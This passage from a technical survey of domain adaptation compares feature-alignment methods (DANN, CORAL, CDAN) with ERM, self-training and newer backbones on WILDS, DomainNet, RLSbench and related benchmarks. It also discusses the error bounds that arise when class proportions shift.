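| FMoW | Accuracy in the worst region (%) | 34.8 (1.5) | 34.1 (0.6) | 34.6 (1.7) |
| iWildCam2020 | Macro F1 | 32.2 (1.2) | 27.9 (0.4) | 31.9 (1.4) |
| PovertyMap | Correlation, worse of urban and rural | 0.49 (0.06) | 0.36 (0.08) | 0.33 (0.10) |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Average precision | 28.3 (0.1) | 26.6 (0.2) | 20.4 (0.8) |
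| Amazon | Accuracy at the 10th percentile (%) | 54.2 (0.8) | 53.3 (0.0) | 53.3 (0.0) |

ERM has the highest average on every dataset. The scores measure different things, so the sizes of the gaps are not comparable between rows:

- Half of the Camelyon17 test patches contain tumour, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.
- FMoW has 62 types of land use, and accuracy can differ widely between regions. In one example from Koh and colleagues, a model got 55.3% of images right in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa.
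- iWildCam2020 uses macro F1, which counts rare species as much as common ones, because ecologists most need to find the rare ones.
- The PovertyMap score is the correlation between predicted wealth and wealth measured in household surveys, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. It is an average over five ways of dividing the countries into training and test sets.
- For OGB-MolPCBA, a model ranks molecules by how likely they are to be active in a laboratory test. Average precision is high when the truly active molecules come near the top, and the benchmark averages it over 128 tests.
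- The Amazon score is the accuracy that the model reaches or exceeds for 90% of reviewers. A model can't do well by serving only people who write typical reviews.

About half of the twelve gaps between ERM and an alignment method are too small to mean much. On FMoW, all three methods are within a point of each other, with standard deviations of up to 1.7 points. DANN's gap on iWildCam2020 is also too small to mean much, and the 0.9-point gaps on Amazon are about as large as ERM's standard deviation.

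Results on Camelyon17 are harder to interpret because individual runs differ so much. If each method had the ten runs that WILDS asks for, the standard errors of the averages are between two and three points. CORAL's 4.1-point deficit could then easily be chance, but DANN's 13.6-point deficit could not. The other clear losses are CORAL's on iWildCam2020 and both methods' on PovertyMap and OGB-MolPCBA. Alignment therefore made no detectable difference in about half the comparisons and hurt performance in the rest.

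On PovertyMap, alignment hurt performance in the training countries as well as in new ones. The correlation on held-out places in the training countries fell from 0.66 with ERM to 0.54 with CORAL and 0.50 with DANN. The alignment losses apparently made the features less informative about wealth in general, rather than just failing to make them transfer to new countries.

The 819,120 unlabelled images for iWildCam2020 come from 3,215 cameras other than the test cameras, so alignment could have helped only if features shared across more cameras also worked on the test cameras. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well DANN or CORAL would work with unlabelled images from the cameras where the model will be used.

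### Why augmentation mattered so much on Camelyon17

Augmentation raised ERM's accuracy on Camelyon17 from 70.8% to 82.0% without any data from the test hospital. Earlier studies had found that staining differences were the main source of variation between hospitals in this kind of data. Colour jitter, one of the random augmentations, imitates these differences. A network trained on many recoloured versions of a patch is less likely to rely on the exact colours of the training hospitals' slides.

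Augmentation helped much less on the other image datasets. With it, ERM gained 1.1 points on FMoW and 1.6 on iWildCam2020, while its correlation on PovertyMap fell from 0.50 to 0.49. Random colour changes and rotations don't reproduce new buildings, unfamiliar vegetation or the differences between two countries' villages.

ERM with augmentation did better here than both CORAL with augmentation (77.9%) and ERM without it (70.8%). Comparing only the latter two would suggest a seven-point gain from alignment, but only CORAL had augmentation in that comparison. DANN with augmentation scored 68.4%, slightly below ERM without it.

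Knowing that staining is the problem also allows more targeted fixes than generic colour changes. Koh and colleagues point to stain-specific augmentation, which in earlier work had closed the gap on a variant of this dataset, and to normalization methods that standardize colours across slides. To separate these techniques from general-purpose algorithms, they planned two leaderboard tracks for Camelyon17, one that forbids colour augmentation and pretrained networks and one that allows both.

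### What other methods got from the same unlabelled data

Two other methods did benefit from the unlabelled data. This makes it more likely that CORAL and DANN failed because of a weakness in alignment rather than because the data were useless.

Noisy Student is a form of self-training. A teacher network trains on the labelled data and predicts labels for the unlabelled examples. A student network then trains on both sets, with strong augmentation and some of its features randomly switched off. The student becomes the next teacher, and Sagawa and colleagues ran this cycle twice.

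SwAV is a contrastive pretraining method that assigns images to clusters and trains the network to give different altered views of one image the same assignment. Sagawa and colleagues first trained the network with SwAV on the unlabelled images, then fine-tuned it on the labelled source data with ordinary ERM. Neither step required source and target features to be similar.

For some datasets, the benchmark had hidden the labels of the "unlabelled" examples. Sagawa and colleagues used these labels to train ERM on the labelled and "unlabelled" examples together, which gives a rough ceiling for what a method could achieve if it guessed every hidden label correctly. None of the test examples were in the training data. The last column of the table gives these ceilings where labels were available.

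| Dataset | ERM | Noisy Student | SwAV | ERM with the hidden labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 82.0 | 86.7 | 91.4 | – |
| FMoW | 34.8 | 37.8 | 36.3 | 58.7 |
| iWildCam2020 | 32.2 | 32.1 | 29.0 | 44.0 |
| PovertyMap | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.45 | – |
| OGB-MolPCBA | 28.3 | 27.5 | – | – |
| Amazon | 54.2 | – | – | 56.4 |

On Camelyon17, SwAV beat ERM by 9.4 points, while DANN, using unlabelled slides from the same target hospital, fell 13.6 points below ERM. SwAV's results also varied less across seeds, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points compared with 7.4 for ERM. Noisy Student gained 4.7 points and was similarly consistent. So the unlabelled slides contained useful information that DANN and CORAL failed to use. But SwAV's pretraining took about three days on four GPUs for each dataset, while CORAL and DANN took less than a day on one.

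Both methods also gained a little on FMoW, but neither helped on iWildCam2020 or PovertyMap. Other self-training methods did badly even on Camelyon17. Pseudo-Label, which trains on the network's own current predictions, scored 67.7%. FixMatch, which labels lightly altered images and trains on heavily altered versions of the same images, scored 71.0%. Pseudo-Label and FixMatch update their labels with every batch from the start of training, while Noisy Student creates labels only after its teacher has finished training. Sagawa and colleagues suggested that changing the labels constantly may do harm.

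Training on the extra data with its labels shows how much there was left to gain. On FMoW, the labels of 173,208 target images raised accuracy in the worst region by 24 points, to 58.7%. Noisy Student gained three of those points without the labels, and alignment gained none. On iWildCam2020, labels from other cameras raised macro F1 by about 12 points, to 44.0, even though none of the extra images came from the test cameras. On Amazon, the labels added only 2.2 points, so no method was likely to gain much from unlabelled reviews, and the result is weaker evidence against alignment than the one on FMoW.

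### A success on DomainNet that did not carry over

A faulty implementation could have produced the same poor results, so Sagawa and colleagues also tested their code on DomainNet, with photographs as the source and sketches as the target. They used all 345 classes and a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives accuracy on held-out photographs and sketches.

| Method | Photographs (%) | Sketches (%) |
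|---|---|---|
| ERM | 82.5 | 35.9 |
| CORAL | 79.1 | 33.6 |
| DANN | 77.8 | 39.4 |
| SwAV | 79.0 | 38.2 |
| Noisy Student | 82.0 | 39.7 |
| FixMatch | 80.8 | 50.2 |

DANN gained 3.5 points on sketches but lost 4.7 points on photographs. Its 39.4% is close to the 40.0% that an earlier study reported for DANN on the same pair, so a bug probably doesn't explain its losses on WILDS. CORAL did worse than ERM on sketches too, so it had no success on DomainNet to carry over to WILDS. Sagawa and colleagues also found no published result to check CORAL's against, so an implementation problem is harder to rule out.

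Several differences between the two tests could explain why DANN's gain didn't carry over. The first is model selection. On DomainNet, Sagawa and colleagues followed common practice and tuned on target labels, while on WILDS they tuned on a third distribution. Musgrave and colleagues had found that DANN's gain on a smaller version of DomainNet disappeared when they selected models without target labels, so the 3.5-point gain may overstate what a user would get. But model selection can't be the only reason, because a poor choice of $\lambda$ alone would not usually make a method 13.6 points worse than ERM.

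WILDS also mixes many smaller shifts, whereas going from photographs to sketches is one large change of style. That change affects every class in roughly the same way, so a network can remove much of it and still tell a clock from a butterfly. In FMoW, the source covers five regions over 11 years, and the target covers the same regions over two later years. Sagawa and colleagues pooled all the source images into one group and all the target images into another, but suggested that methods that keep the individual domains separate might do better. With pooling, an alignment loss could fall because the images from the best-covered regions match, without helping the region where the model is worst.

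Class proportions also differ between the labelled and unlabelled Camelyon17 patches. The labelled set is balanced by design, half tumour and half normal, but the unlabelled patches were sampled at random, and about 95% of the patches on a slide are normal. To align the two sets of features, DANN has to give many normal patches from the target hospital the same features as tumour patches from the source hospitals. This could explain much of DANN's loss, but it doesn't explain CORAL's 11-point loss in the first release, because CORAL then compared only training hospitals, which had equal numbers of tumour and normal patches.

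Something similar may have happened on PovertyMap. If the target countries are poorer than the source countries, a network whose features have the same distribution in both will tend to predict the same distribution of wealth for both. Sagawa and colleagues ran no experiments to separate these explanations, so it isn't clear how much each one contributes.

DomainNet was also a poor guide for FixMatch, which is not an alignment method. FixMatch beat ERM by 14.3 points on DomainNet's sketches but lost to it by 11 points on Camelyon17 and by 2.7 on FMoW. A large gain on DomainNet is apparently weak evidence that a method will help with a new hospital or later satellite images.

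### Later results with stronger networks

Both releases of WILDS use the same labelled data and metrics, so later results on the official splits are comparable with the ones above, though the networks have changed. On Camelyon17, *HypCBC* (2026) reports average test accuracies over five runs of 94.0% for ERM, 94.0% for CORAL and 93.5% for DANN, with standard deviations between 0.2 and 0.4. All three are above SwAV's 91.4% from 2021. DANN no longer trails ERM by a large margin, but alignment still brings no gain. ERM now does worse at the validation hospital (91.2%) than at the test hospital, the reverse of the earlier results.

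Researchers still use Camelyon17 to test adaptation. *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs* (2026) takes the fifth hospital as its target and argues that the shift persists even with strong pretrained features. That may be true, but if ERM is already 94% accurate, a new method can gain at most six points. A comparison with well-trained ERM is therefore essential, but papers on alignment don't always make it central. *Variance Matters* (2025) proposes a better way of sampling batches for alignment losses and tests it on a 14,000-example version of Camelyon17, but it includes ERM only as an ablation, not in the main comparison.

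The best result for alignment on WILDS comes from Gardès, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Who Needs Labels?*. They started from DINOv3, a network with 306 million parameters that had learned from images without labels. They fine-tuned it on several datasets, with and without an alignment loss, and gave DANN and CORAL unlabelled images from the test distribution. On FMoW, these were the accuracies in the worst region:

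| Method | Uses target images | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the whole network | No | 40.5 |
| CORAL | Yes | 45.9 |
| DANN | Yes | 46.2 |
| Group DRO | No | 46.4 |
| Frozen DINOv3 with a small trained classifier | No | 45.0 |

Both alignment methods improved on ordinary fine-tuning by more than five points. Gardès and colleagues tried three values of $\lambda$ for each method, and all six runs beat fine-tuning, so the gain doesn't depend on one lucky choice of $\lambda$.

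However, two methods that never saw a target image did about as well as DANN and CORAL. Group DRO gives more weight to whichever group of training examples currently has the highest loss, and here the groups were the years in which the satellites took the images. The other method kept DINOv3 frozen and trained only a small classifier on its features. The fine-tuned network used the same type of classifier, so updating the rest of the network had lowered its score by 4.5 points. DANN and CORAL seem mostly to have prevented that drop. They beat the frozen network by about one point, and since Gardès and colleagues give no spread across seeds for these methods, the difference could be due to chance.

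In their iWildCam2020 experiments, DANN and CORAL had target images, which they lacked in the 2021 study. Both scored 38.5, compared with 43.4 for ordinary fine-tuning and 51.4 for the frozen network. The backbone matters a great deal here, as *Proposal2Adapter* (2026) got only 35.2 from fine-tuning one of CLIP's image encoders. CORAL was also very sensitive to its weight $\lambda$. Its score fell from 38.5 to 24.6 as $\lambda$ rose from 0.01 to 1, a range that overlaps with the one Sagawa and colleagues searched.

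Gardès and colleagues' own method, FINO, uses DANN's gradient reversal more selectively. It continues DINOv3's training without task labels, on source images only, and adds losses based on metadata. On FMoW, one loss encourages the features to reflect the part of the world that an image shows, and another uses gradient reversal to remove information about the year. DANN, by contrast, removes whatever distinguishes source from target, including differences that the classifier may need. With a small classifier on top, FINO scored 53.3%, against 48.4% for the same training without metadata. When Gardès and colleagues instead encouraged the features to reflect all 13 available metadata fields, the score was again 48.4%.

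## What happens when class proportions change

Source and target often differ in how common each class is. A new hospital may see more tumours than the training hospitals did, and a camera in a new valley may photograph mostly deer. If alignment removes this difference from the features, some errors become unavoidable.

### Why perfect alignment forces errors

Suppose positives make up 50% of the source and 90% of the target, and alignment succeeds completely, so the features have the same distribution in both domains. The classifier sees only the features, so it predicts "positive" at the same rate $r$ in both. On the source, half the examples are positive, so its error rate is at least $|r-0.5|$. On the target it is at least $|r-0.9|$. Whatever $r$ is,

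$$\epsilon_S+\epsilon_T\;\ge\;|r-0.5|+|r-0.9|\;\ge\;0.4.$$

When features are perfectly aligned, a classifier predicts "positive" for the same fraction $r$ of the source and the target. If 50% of the source and 90% of the target are positive, a classifier that makes no mistakes on the source has $r=0.5$, so it gets at least 40% of the target wrong. Without alignment, the two fractions can differ, so a classifier can be correct on both.

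*Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (Wu, Kaushik and colleagues, 2019) proves that for any source and target proportions, the target error is at least the difference between them if the features match exactly and the source error is zero. The paper also tests the 50%-to-90% shift on synthetic data with one cluster of points per class. Source-only training scored 89.4% on the target and DANN 59.1%, very close to the 60% ceiling in the example. When the target classes were balanced too, DANN scored above 99%.

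Imperfect alignment only softens the limit. If the classifier predicts "positive" 10 points more often on the target than on the source, the two error rates still sum to at least 0.3. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a general version for two classes:

$$\epsilon_S+\epsilon_T\;\ge\;\tfrac12\Big(d_{JS}(Y_S,Y_T)-d_{JS}(Z_S,Z_T)\Big)^2.$$

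Here $Y_S$ and $Y_T$ are the class proportions in the two domains, $Z_S$ and $Z_T$ are the feature distributions, and $d_{JS}$ is the Jensen-Shannon distance. To compute it for two distributions $P$ and $Q$, take their average $M$ and then

$$d_{JS}(P,Q)=\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum P\log_2\tfrac{P}{M}+\tfrac12\sum Q\log_2\tfrac{Q}{M}}.$$

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The bound applies when the class proportions are at least as far apart as the features. Perfect alignment reduces the distance between the features to zero, which gives the highest minimum joint error under the bound for the given class proportions.

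For the 50%-to-90% shift, the bound is only about 0.07, far below the 0.4 from the direct calculation. It also misses other failures. If alignment swaps clocks and butterflies while both are equally common, the joint error is 1 but the bound is zero. The bound is still useful because it depends directly on the distance between the features, which an alignment loss reduces. Zhao and colleagues showed that it holds even with a separate feature network for each domain, and later work extended it to many classes and to CDAN.

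Zhao and colleagues then trained DANN on pairs of digit datasets with different digit frequencies. Target accuracy peaked within ten iterations and then slowly declined, while source accuracy kept rising. A user who watches only source accuracy would keep training while target accuracy fell.

### Relaxing or reweighting the alignment

Matching the two distributions exactly is stricter than necessary. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, argued that it is enough for the source to cover the target, meaning that every target example has enough labelled source examples near it in feature space. This works only if the features keep the information needed to classify the target, which nobody can check without target labels.

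Johansson and colleagues tested DANN with MNIST digits as both source and target, removing one digit class after another from the target. Source-only training should do well here, since the source covers everything in the target, but DANN's errors rose steadily as digits were removed. With the coloured MNIST-M digits as the target, DANN helped at first but eventually did no better than source-only training. They then froze DANN's features and trained a new classifier on target labels. It did almost as well as a network trained entirely on the target, so the features could still separate the digits, but the source classifier was putting its boundaries in the wrong places.

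Wu and colleagues turned coverage into a training loss. Their relaxed alignment only requires the target's feature density to satisfy $p_T(z)\le c\,p_S(z)$ everywhere, for some constant $c\ge 1$. Setting $c=1$ gives ordinary alignment, and the 50%-to-90% shift needs $c$ to be at least $0.9/0.5=1.8$. On the synthetic data, one version of the method scored 99.9% at all three values of $c$ they tried. Another averaged 66.0% at $c=1.5$, with a standard deviation of 41.6 points across runs.

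On real digits, where the target had only half of the classes, DANN was less accurate than source-only training in three of four tests, by 12 to 31 points. Most relaxed versions beat DANN there. But relaxation lowers accuracy when the classes are balanced. From USPS digits to MNIST, DANN scored 81.9% and the relaxed versions scored between 58.5% and 78.8%. The right value of $c$ therefore depends on how much the proportions have changed, which the user doesn't know.

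*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes et al., 2020) instead keeps exact alignment but reweights the source first. In the discriminator's loss, each source example of class $y$ gets the weight $w_y=p_T(y)/p_S(y)$. In the running example, positives get a weight of 1.8 and negatives 0.2, so the weighted source has 90% positives, like the target, and matching the features no longer forces errors. Applying these weights to DANN and CDAN gives importance-weighted DANN (IW-DANN) and importance-weighted CDAN (IW-CDAN).

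The weights must be estimated from unlabelled target data. Suppose the classifier correctly classifies 80% of each class on the source and predicts "positive" for 74% of the target. If its error rates are the same on the target, 90% of the target must be positive, because $0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.2=0.74$. With more classes, the same reasoning gives linear equations for the weights $w$, $Cw=\mu$, where $C$ holds the joint frequencies of predicted and true classes on the source and $\mu$ holds the frequencies of predicted classes on the target. Tachet des Combes and colleagues solve these equations approximately after every epoch and average the result with the previous weights.

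The method assumes that each class has the same feature distribution in both domains. If this holds, the source and target error rates sum to at most twice the source error rate on the worst class. But at the start of training, the classifier usually makes different mistakes on the target than on the source, so the first weights can be wrong.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues showed that class imbalance can remove most of DANN's gain over source-only training. On VisDA, DANN scored 61.9% and source-only training 48.4%. After they removed 70% of the source images in half of the classes, DANN's lead shrank from 13.5 points to 3.8, while IW-DANN scored 60.2%, 11 points above source-only training. With the same change on Office-Home, DANN beat source-only training by half a point and IW-DANN beat it by 6.3 points. These scores are the best target accuracies reached during training, so they rely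 on oracle selection.

### RLSbench: 560 shifts in style and proportions

Most of these tests used digits or a few modified benchmarks. *RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) is a much broader test in which both the appearance of the classes and their proportions change. It covers 56 source-target pairs from 14 datasets, including DomainNet, VisDA, FMoW and Camelyon17, and more than 30,000 trained models.

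For each pair, they left the source unchanged and drew new class proportions for the target from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating random proportions. They changed only the target because practitioners can often curate their training data but have little control over the data the model is later used on. They set the severity with the parameter $\alpha$, using values of 10, 3, 1 and 0.5, and also tested the original proportions. Under their formula, $\alpha=0.5$ is extreme. If the target originally has many equally common classes, two random examples drawn after the change would belong to the same class about two thirds of the time. Five levels of severity and two random draws for each pair give 560 shifts.

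Garg and colleagues selected models without using target labels. They tuned the learning rate and weight decay for source-only training on held-out source data, then reused those values for every method. They also used published defaults, such as an alignment weight of 1. Better tuning might have improved DANN's results.

On the image datasets, the results by severity were:

- With the original proportions, or with $\alpha$ at 10 or 3, DANN and CDAN often beat source-only training, and the changed proportions made little difference.
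- With $\alpha$ at 1 or 0.5, both methods got worse and often fell below source-only training.
- IW-DANN and IW-CDAN did somewhat better than the unweighted versions, but under severe shifts they also often fell below source-only training.

The tabular datasets showed much the same pattern. On the text dataset (CivilComments), DANN and IW-DANN got worse as the shift grew, while CDAN and IW-CDAN were less sensitive. The benchmark tested CORAL only as a transformation of a trained model's features at test time, so it can't show how well CORAL's training loss works when class proportions change.

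The per-dataset scores below are accuracies (%) averaged over all severity levels. Entity13, Entity30, Living17 and Nonliving26 are built from ImageNet, with different subtypes of each class in source and target. Garg and colleagues trained models on these four datasets from scratch, because ImageNet pretraining would already have included the target subtypes.

| Dataset | Pretrained weights | Source-only | DANN | IW-DANN | CDAN | IW-CDAN |
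|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 89.1 | 90.9 | 90.8 | 90.0 | 89.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | 76.7 | 74.8 | 74.8 | 74.6 | 74.7 |
| FMoW | ImageNet | 69.0 | 60.1 | 60.3 | 60.8 | 61.1 |
| Camelyon17 | None | 77.0 | 86.7 | 85.9 | 85.5 | 84.3 |
| DomainNet | ImageNet | 50.5 | 51.9 | 52.1 | 54.4 | 54.3 |
| Entity13 | None | 80.1 | 78.3 | 78.8 | 79.7 | 79.3 |
| Entity30 | None | 69.8 | 67.9 | 68.4 | 68.5 | 69.3 |
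| Living17 | None | 69.3 | 72.1 | 69.9 | 70.7 | 70.7 |
| Nonliving26 | None | 63.9 | 61.7 | 62.0 | 62.5 | 64.5 |
| Office-Home | ImageNet | 59.4 | 66.1 | 65.8 | 66.2 | 66.2 |
| VisDA | ImageNet | 53.4 | 69.7 | 69.8 | 72.6 | 72.8 |
| **Image average** | | 68.9 | 70.9 | 70.8 | 71.4 | 71.5 |
| CivilComments | DistilBERT | 86.8 | 86.6 | 87.0 | 86.9 | 87.2 |
| Retiring Adults | None | 77.4 | 77.2 | 77.4 | 78.1 | 78.4 |
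| MIMIC Readmissions | None | 57.6 | 56.4 | 56.5 | 56.7 | 56.7 |

(Retiring Adults is an income prediction task based on US census surveys, and MIMIC Readmissions is about which patients will return to hospital.)

DANN's average gain on images is two points, and about three quarters of that comes from VisDA. Over the other ten image datasets, the average gain is about half a point. The VisDA gain also depends on the baseline. Strong augmentation helped source-only training by five points on FMoW but hurt it by five on VisDA, so DANN's lead on VisDA is 16 points over source-only training with augmentation and 11 over source-only training without it, which scored 58.5%. The averages also include some easy cases, because for nearly every dataset one of the "targets" is a held-out part of the source with only the class proportions changed.

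On Camelyon17, DANN beats the baseline by almost 10 points, which is surprising because it clearly lost to ERM in WILDS. The unlabelled patches in WILDS were mostly normal tissue, while Garg and colleagues took theirs from labelled sets that WILDS had balanced, and then varied the class proportions. This difference suggests that mismatched proportions may have hurt DANN in WILDS. But DANN's gain here is an average that includes severe shifts in proportions, so mismatch is probably not the whole explanation. The baselines and the mix of test hospitals also differ.

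### Correcting the proportions in two steps

Garg and colleagues also tested two known corrections that work with almost any adaptation method.

The first changes the training data. Before training, it resamples the source so that every class is equally common. At the start of each epoch, the current model predicts labels for the target examples, and the method resamples the target so that every predicted class is equally common. The target ends up only roughly balanced, because some predictions are wrong. DANN then aligns two datasets with similar class proportions, so matching their features forces few errors.

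The resulting classifier expects balanced classes, so the second step adjusts it to the real target. They estimate the target proportions $\hat p_T(y)$, multiply the classifier's probabilities $f_y(x)$ by them, and rescale:

$$f'_y(x)=\frac{\hat p_T(y)\,f_y(x)}{\sum_k \hat p_T(k)\,f_k(x)}.$$

For example, a model trained on balanced data may give an image a 40% chance of being positive. If 90% of the target data is positive, the adjusted probability is $0.36/(0.36+0.06)$, or about 86%, and the prediction changes from negative to positive.

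They mostly estimated the class proportions with a regularized version of the equations behind IW-DANN. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) reports that an expectation-maximization method, which alternates between updating the proportions and the predicted labels, has performed best among estimators applied after training. Both approaches assume that each class looks the same in source and target, so a better estimator doesn't remove the main weakness.

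Garg and colleagues report that the two steps often add 2 to 10 points of accuracy when class proportions change a lot, and change it by less than 0.5 points when they don't. The gains are much smaller when averaged over all severities, because the milder shifts leave little to correct. On the image datasets, average accuracy rises from 70.9% to 71.8% for DANN and from 71.4% to 72.3% for CDAN. Under severe shifts, both corrected methods beat IW-DANN and IW-CDAN. One possible reason, which Garg and colleagues draw from earlier work, is that large networks trained for many epochs fit every example anyway, so weighting the loss has little effect, whereas resampling changes how often the network sees each example.

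On FMoW, the corrections lowered DANN's accuracy from 60.1% to 54.5% and CDAN's from 60.8% to 55.2%. Resampling alone accounted for about two thirds of each drop, and the rest appeared when Garg and colleagues added reweighting. About 40% of DANN's predictions were wrong before the corrections, so sampling by predicted class may well have produced a target set far from balanced.

Reweighting can also help a source-only model. It raised accuracy from 86.8% to 89.1% on CivilComments and from 77.4% to 80.0% on Retiring Adults. But it lowered accuracy by one to two points on DomainNet, VisDA and Office-Home, where the change of style is large. The model's error rates on the source are then a poor guide to its errors on the target, so the estimated class proportions are inaccurate. On images and tables, models trained with adaptation gave better estimates than source-only models, which modestly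 supports combining alignment with reweighting.

### Corrected alignment against corrected self-training

The same corrections work with self-training, so an alignment method has to beat corrected self-training as well as source-only training. The table gives accuracies (%) on the image datasets, again averaged over severities. Source-only training uses only the reweighting step. BN-adapt, which needs much less compute, recomputes the means and standard deviations in a trained model's batch normalization layers on target images.

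| Method | Average, uncorrected | Average, corrected | Camelyon17, corrected | DomainNet, corrected | FMoW, corrected | VisDA, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 68.9 | 69.0 | 77.9 | 48.2 | 70.3 | 52.1 |
| BN-adapt | 69.7 | 70.9 | 89.3 | 49.8 | 65.6 | 58.8 |
| DANN | 70.9 | 71.8 | 88.8 | 53.5 | 54.5 | 73.2 |
| CDAN | 71.4 | 72.3 | 88.5 | 54.3 | 55.2 | 75.3 |
| Noisy Student | 69.7 | 69.6 | 79.3 | 49.5 | 68.0 | 54.3 |
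| FixMatch | 73.4 | 74.1 | 86.8 | 57.8 | 66.7 | 73.8 |

FixMatch has the best average and beats CDAN on eight of the eleven image datasets. CDAN wins on Camelyon17, Living17 and VisDA, by less than two points each. About half of FixMatch's lead in the average comes from FMoW, where CDAN does badly, and without that dataset the lead is 0.9 points. Self-training methods in general are not reliably better than alignment, since Noisy Student, the most dependable self-training method in WILDS, does worse than both alignment methods here. *Contrastive Conditional Alignment based on Label Shift Calibration for Imbalanced Domain Adaptation* (2024) points out that a self-trained model can be too confident in its pseudo-labels and then train on its own mistakes.

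Alignment's advantage over simpler methods also varies by dataset. On VisDA, CDAN beats BN-adapt by more than 16 points. On Camelyon17, BN-adapt does slightly better than either alignment method and needs no adversarial training, perhaps because staining mostly changes colour and contrast, which normalization can partly undo. On FMoW, reweighted source-only training beats every adaptation method in the table.

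For text and tables, where FixMatch's image augmentations don't apply, Garg and colleagues used the simpler Pseudo-Label method. On CivilComments, reweighted source-only training scored 89.1%, while CDAN and Pseudo-Label, each with both corrections, scored 88.9% and 88.6%. On Retiring Adults, Pseudo-Label scored 80.8%, CDAN 80.4% and source-only training 80.0%. On MIMIC Readmissions, CDAN scored 59.9%, source-only training 59.0% and Pseudo-Label 57.9%. With all the models adjusted for the target's class proportions, alignment gains at most about a point over source-only training on these three datasets.

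## Stronger supervised backbones on DomainNet and VisDA

Most of the results so far come from ResNets and other networks of similar age. Newer pretrained networks make far fewer mistakes on clipart, sketches and photographs after ordinary training on source labels, and adaptation usually still helps them on DomainNet and VisDA. A table that compares a new backbone with old adaptation methods can only show whether switching backbones raises accuracy more than adapting an old one. Testing whether adaptation still helps requires running it on the new backbone.

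### Source-only training on newer backbones

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Broad Study of Pre-training for Domain Generalization and Adaptation*, fine-tuned many pretrained networks on a single source domain. On DomainNet, they trained on real photographs and tested on the other five styles, using all 345 classes and no target images. ConvNeXt-XL, a modern convolutional network, averaged 45.3% accuracy. The best adaptation method in their comparison, SImpAl on a ResNet-101, reached 44.8% and trained on labelled images from five domains as well as unlabelled target images. An image encoder from ALBEF, a model trained on images with captions, reached 50.3% with source-only training.

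This comparison is weak evidence about network design, because ConvNeXt-XL has about eight times as many parameters as ResNet-101. Kim and colleagues also used a version pretrained on ImageNet-22K, which has 14.1 million images, while the ResNet was pretrained on the usual ImageNet-1K, which has 1.2 million. Pretraining on ImageNet-22K instead of ImageNet-1K raised the average accuracy of Swin-B, a mid-sized transformer, from 36.6% to 42.3% on the five DomainNet targets. ConvNeXt-XL also didn't do better on every style. It tied with SImpAl on sketches and did worse on quick drawings, where it got 11.4% right and SImpAl got 18.9%.

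*UDA-Bench* (Kalluri, Ravichandran and Chandraker, 2024) compared designs more fairly, using five networks with between 22 and 30 million parameters, all pretrained on ImageNet-1K and then trained on source labels alone. The table gives target accuracy (%). CUB contains images of bird species, with photographs as the source and drawings as the target. GeoPlaces contains photographs of different kinds of places, with American images as the source and Asian images as the target.

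| Backbone | DomainNet, real to clipart | Office-Home, art to product | CUB | GeoPlaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 44.9 | 53.3 | 52.6 | 36.1 |
| ResMLP-S | 46.6 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 38.1 |
| DeiT3-S | 50.8 | 67.2 | 56.4 | 40.3 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 50.8 | 70.8 | 52.7 | 40.3 |
| Swin-V2-T | 55.5 | 72.6 | 58.9 | 42.5 |

Swin was best on all four, although its input images were slightly larger than the others'. Its 55.5% from photographs to clipart is a point above the best published adaptation result on a ResNet-50 that Kalluri and colleagues cite (54.5%). So on this pair, switching to a network of about the same size worked as well as using a complex adaptation method.

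VisDA is an exception. *Feature-Space Planes Searcher* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports 67.1% for ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, trained only on source data, and 73.9% for CDAN on the older ResNet-101. A better backbone therefore doesn't always make up for the lack of adaptation, at least when the source images are computer renderings.

Part of new backbones' apparent advantage also comes from poor baselines for the old ones. For Office-Home with real photographs as the source, Kim and colleagues list published ResNet-50 scores averaging 51.7% for source-only training and 63.9% for DANN. Their own source-only ResNet-50 averaged 64.1%, so better training of the same network was enough to remove DANN's 12-point lead.

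Kalluri and colleagues found one reason why such baselines vary. They took the public code for several adaptation methods, switched off the adaptation losses and trained on the source data alone. Target accuracy differed widely between codebases, though it should have been the same. The MDD code uses a deeper classifier, the MCC code adds batch normalization, the CDAN code averages predictions over ten crops of each test image, and the AdaMatch code augments the source images more strongly. Researchers who copy a source-only score from one codebase and run their method in another can mistake these differences for the effect of adaptation.

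### Alignment on Swin and ConvNeXt

Kim and colleagues then ran five adaptation methods on Swin-L and ConvNeXt-XL, both pretrained on ImageNet-22K. One of the methods, AFN, trains the network to produce features with larger norms. The table gives target accuracy (%), averaged over five targets for DomainNet and three for Office-Home. The source domain was real photographs in every dataset except iWildCam, where it was images from one set of cameras.

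| Method | DomainNet, Swin-L | DomainNet, ConvNeXt-XL | Office-Home, Swin-L | CUB, Swin-L | iWildCam, Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 45.1 | 45.3 | 82.8 | 73.0 | 81.4 |
| DANN | 49.4 | 48.8 | 86.6 | 82.0 | 68.4 |
| CDAN | 50.4 | 51.2 | 88.4 | 84.3 | 81.5 |
| AFN | 46.4 | 46.7 | 85.7 | 79.9 | 78.9 |
| MDD | 41.5 | 42.8 | 86.5 | 83.6 | 81.1 |
| MCC | 47.1 | 45.6 | 88.3 | 66.7 | 79.5 |

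On DomainNet, DANN added 4.3 points to Swin-L and CDAN added 5.3. DANN improved all five targets, with the largest gains on sketches (6.4 points) and infographics (6.1). Switching from a source-only ResNet-101 to Swin-L added more, at 12 points. A user who can't do both would therefore gain more from changing the backbone than from adding alignment, but doing both clearly helped on DomainNet.

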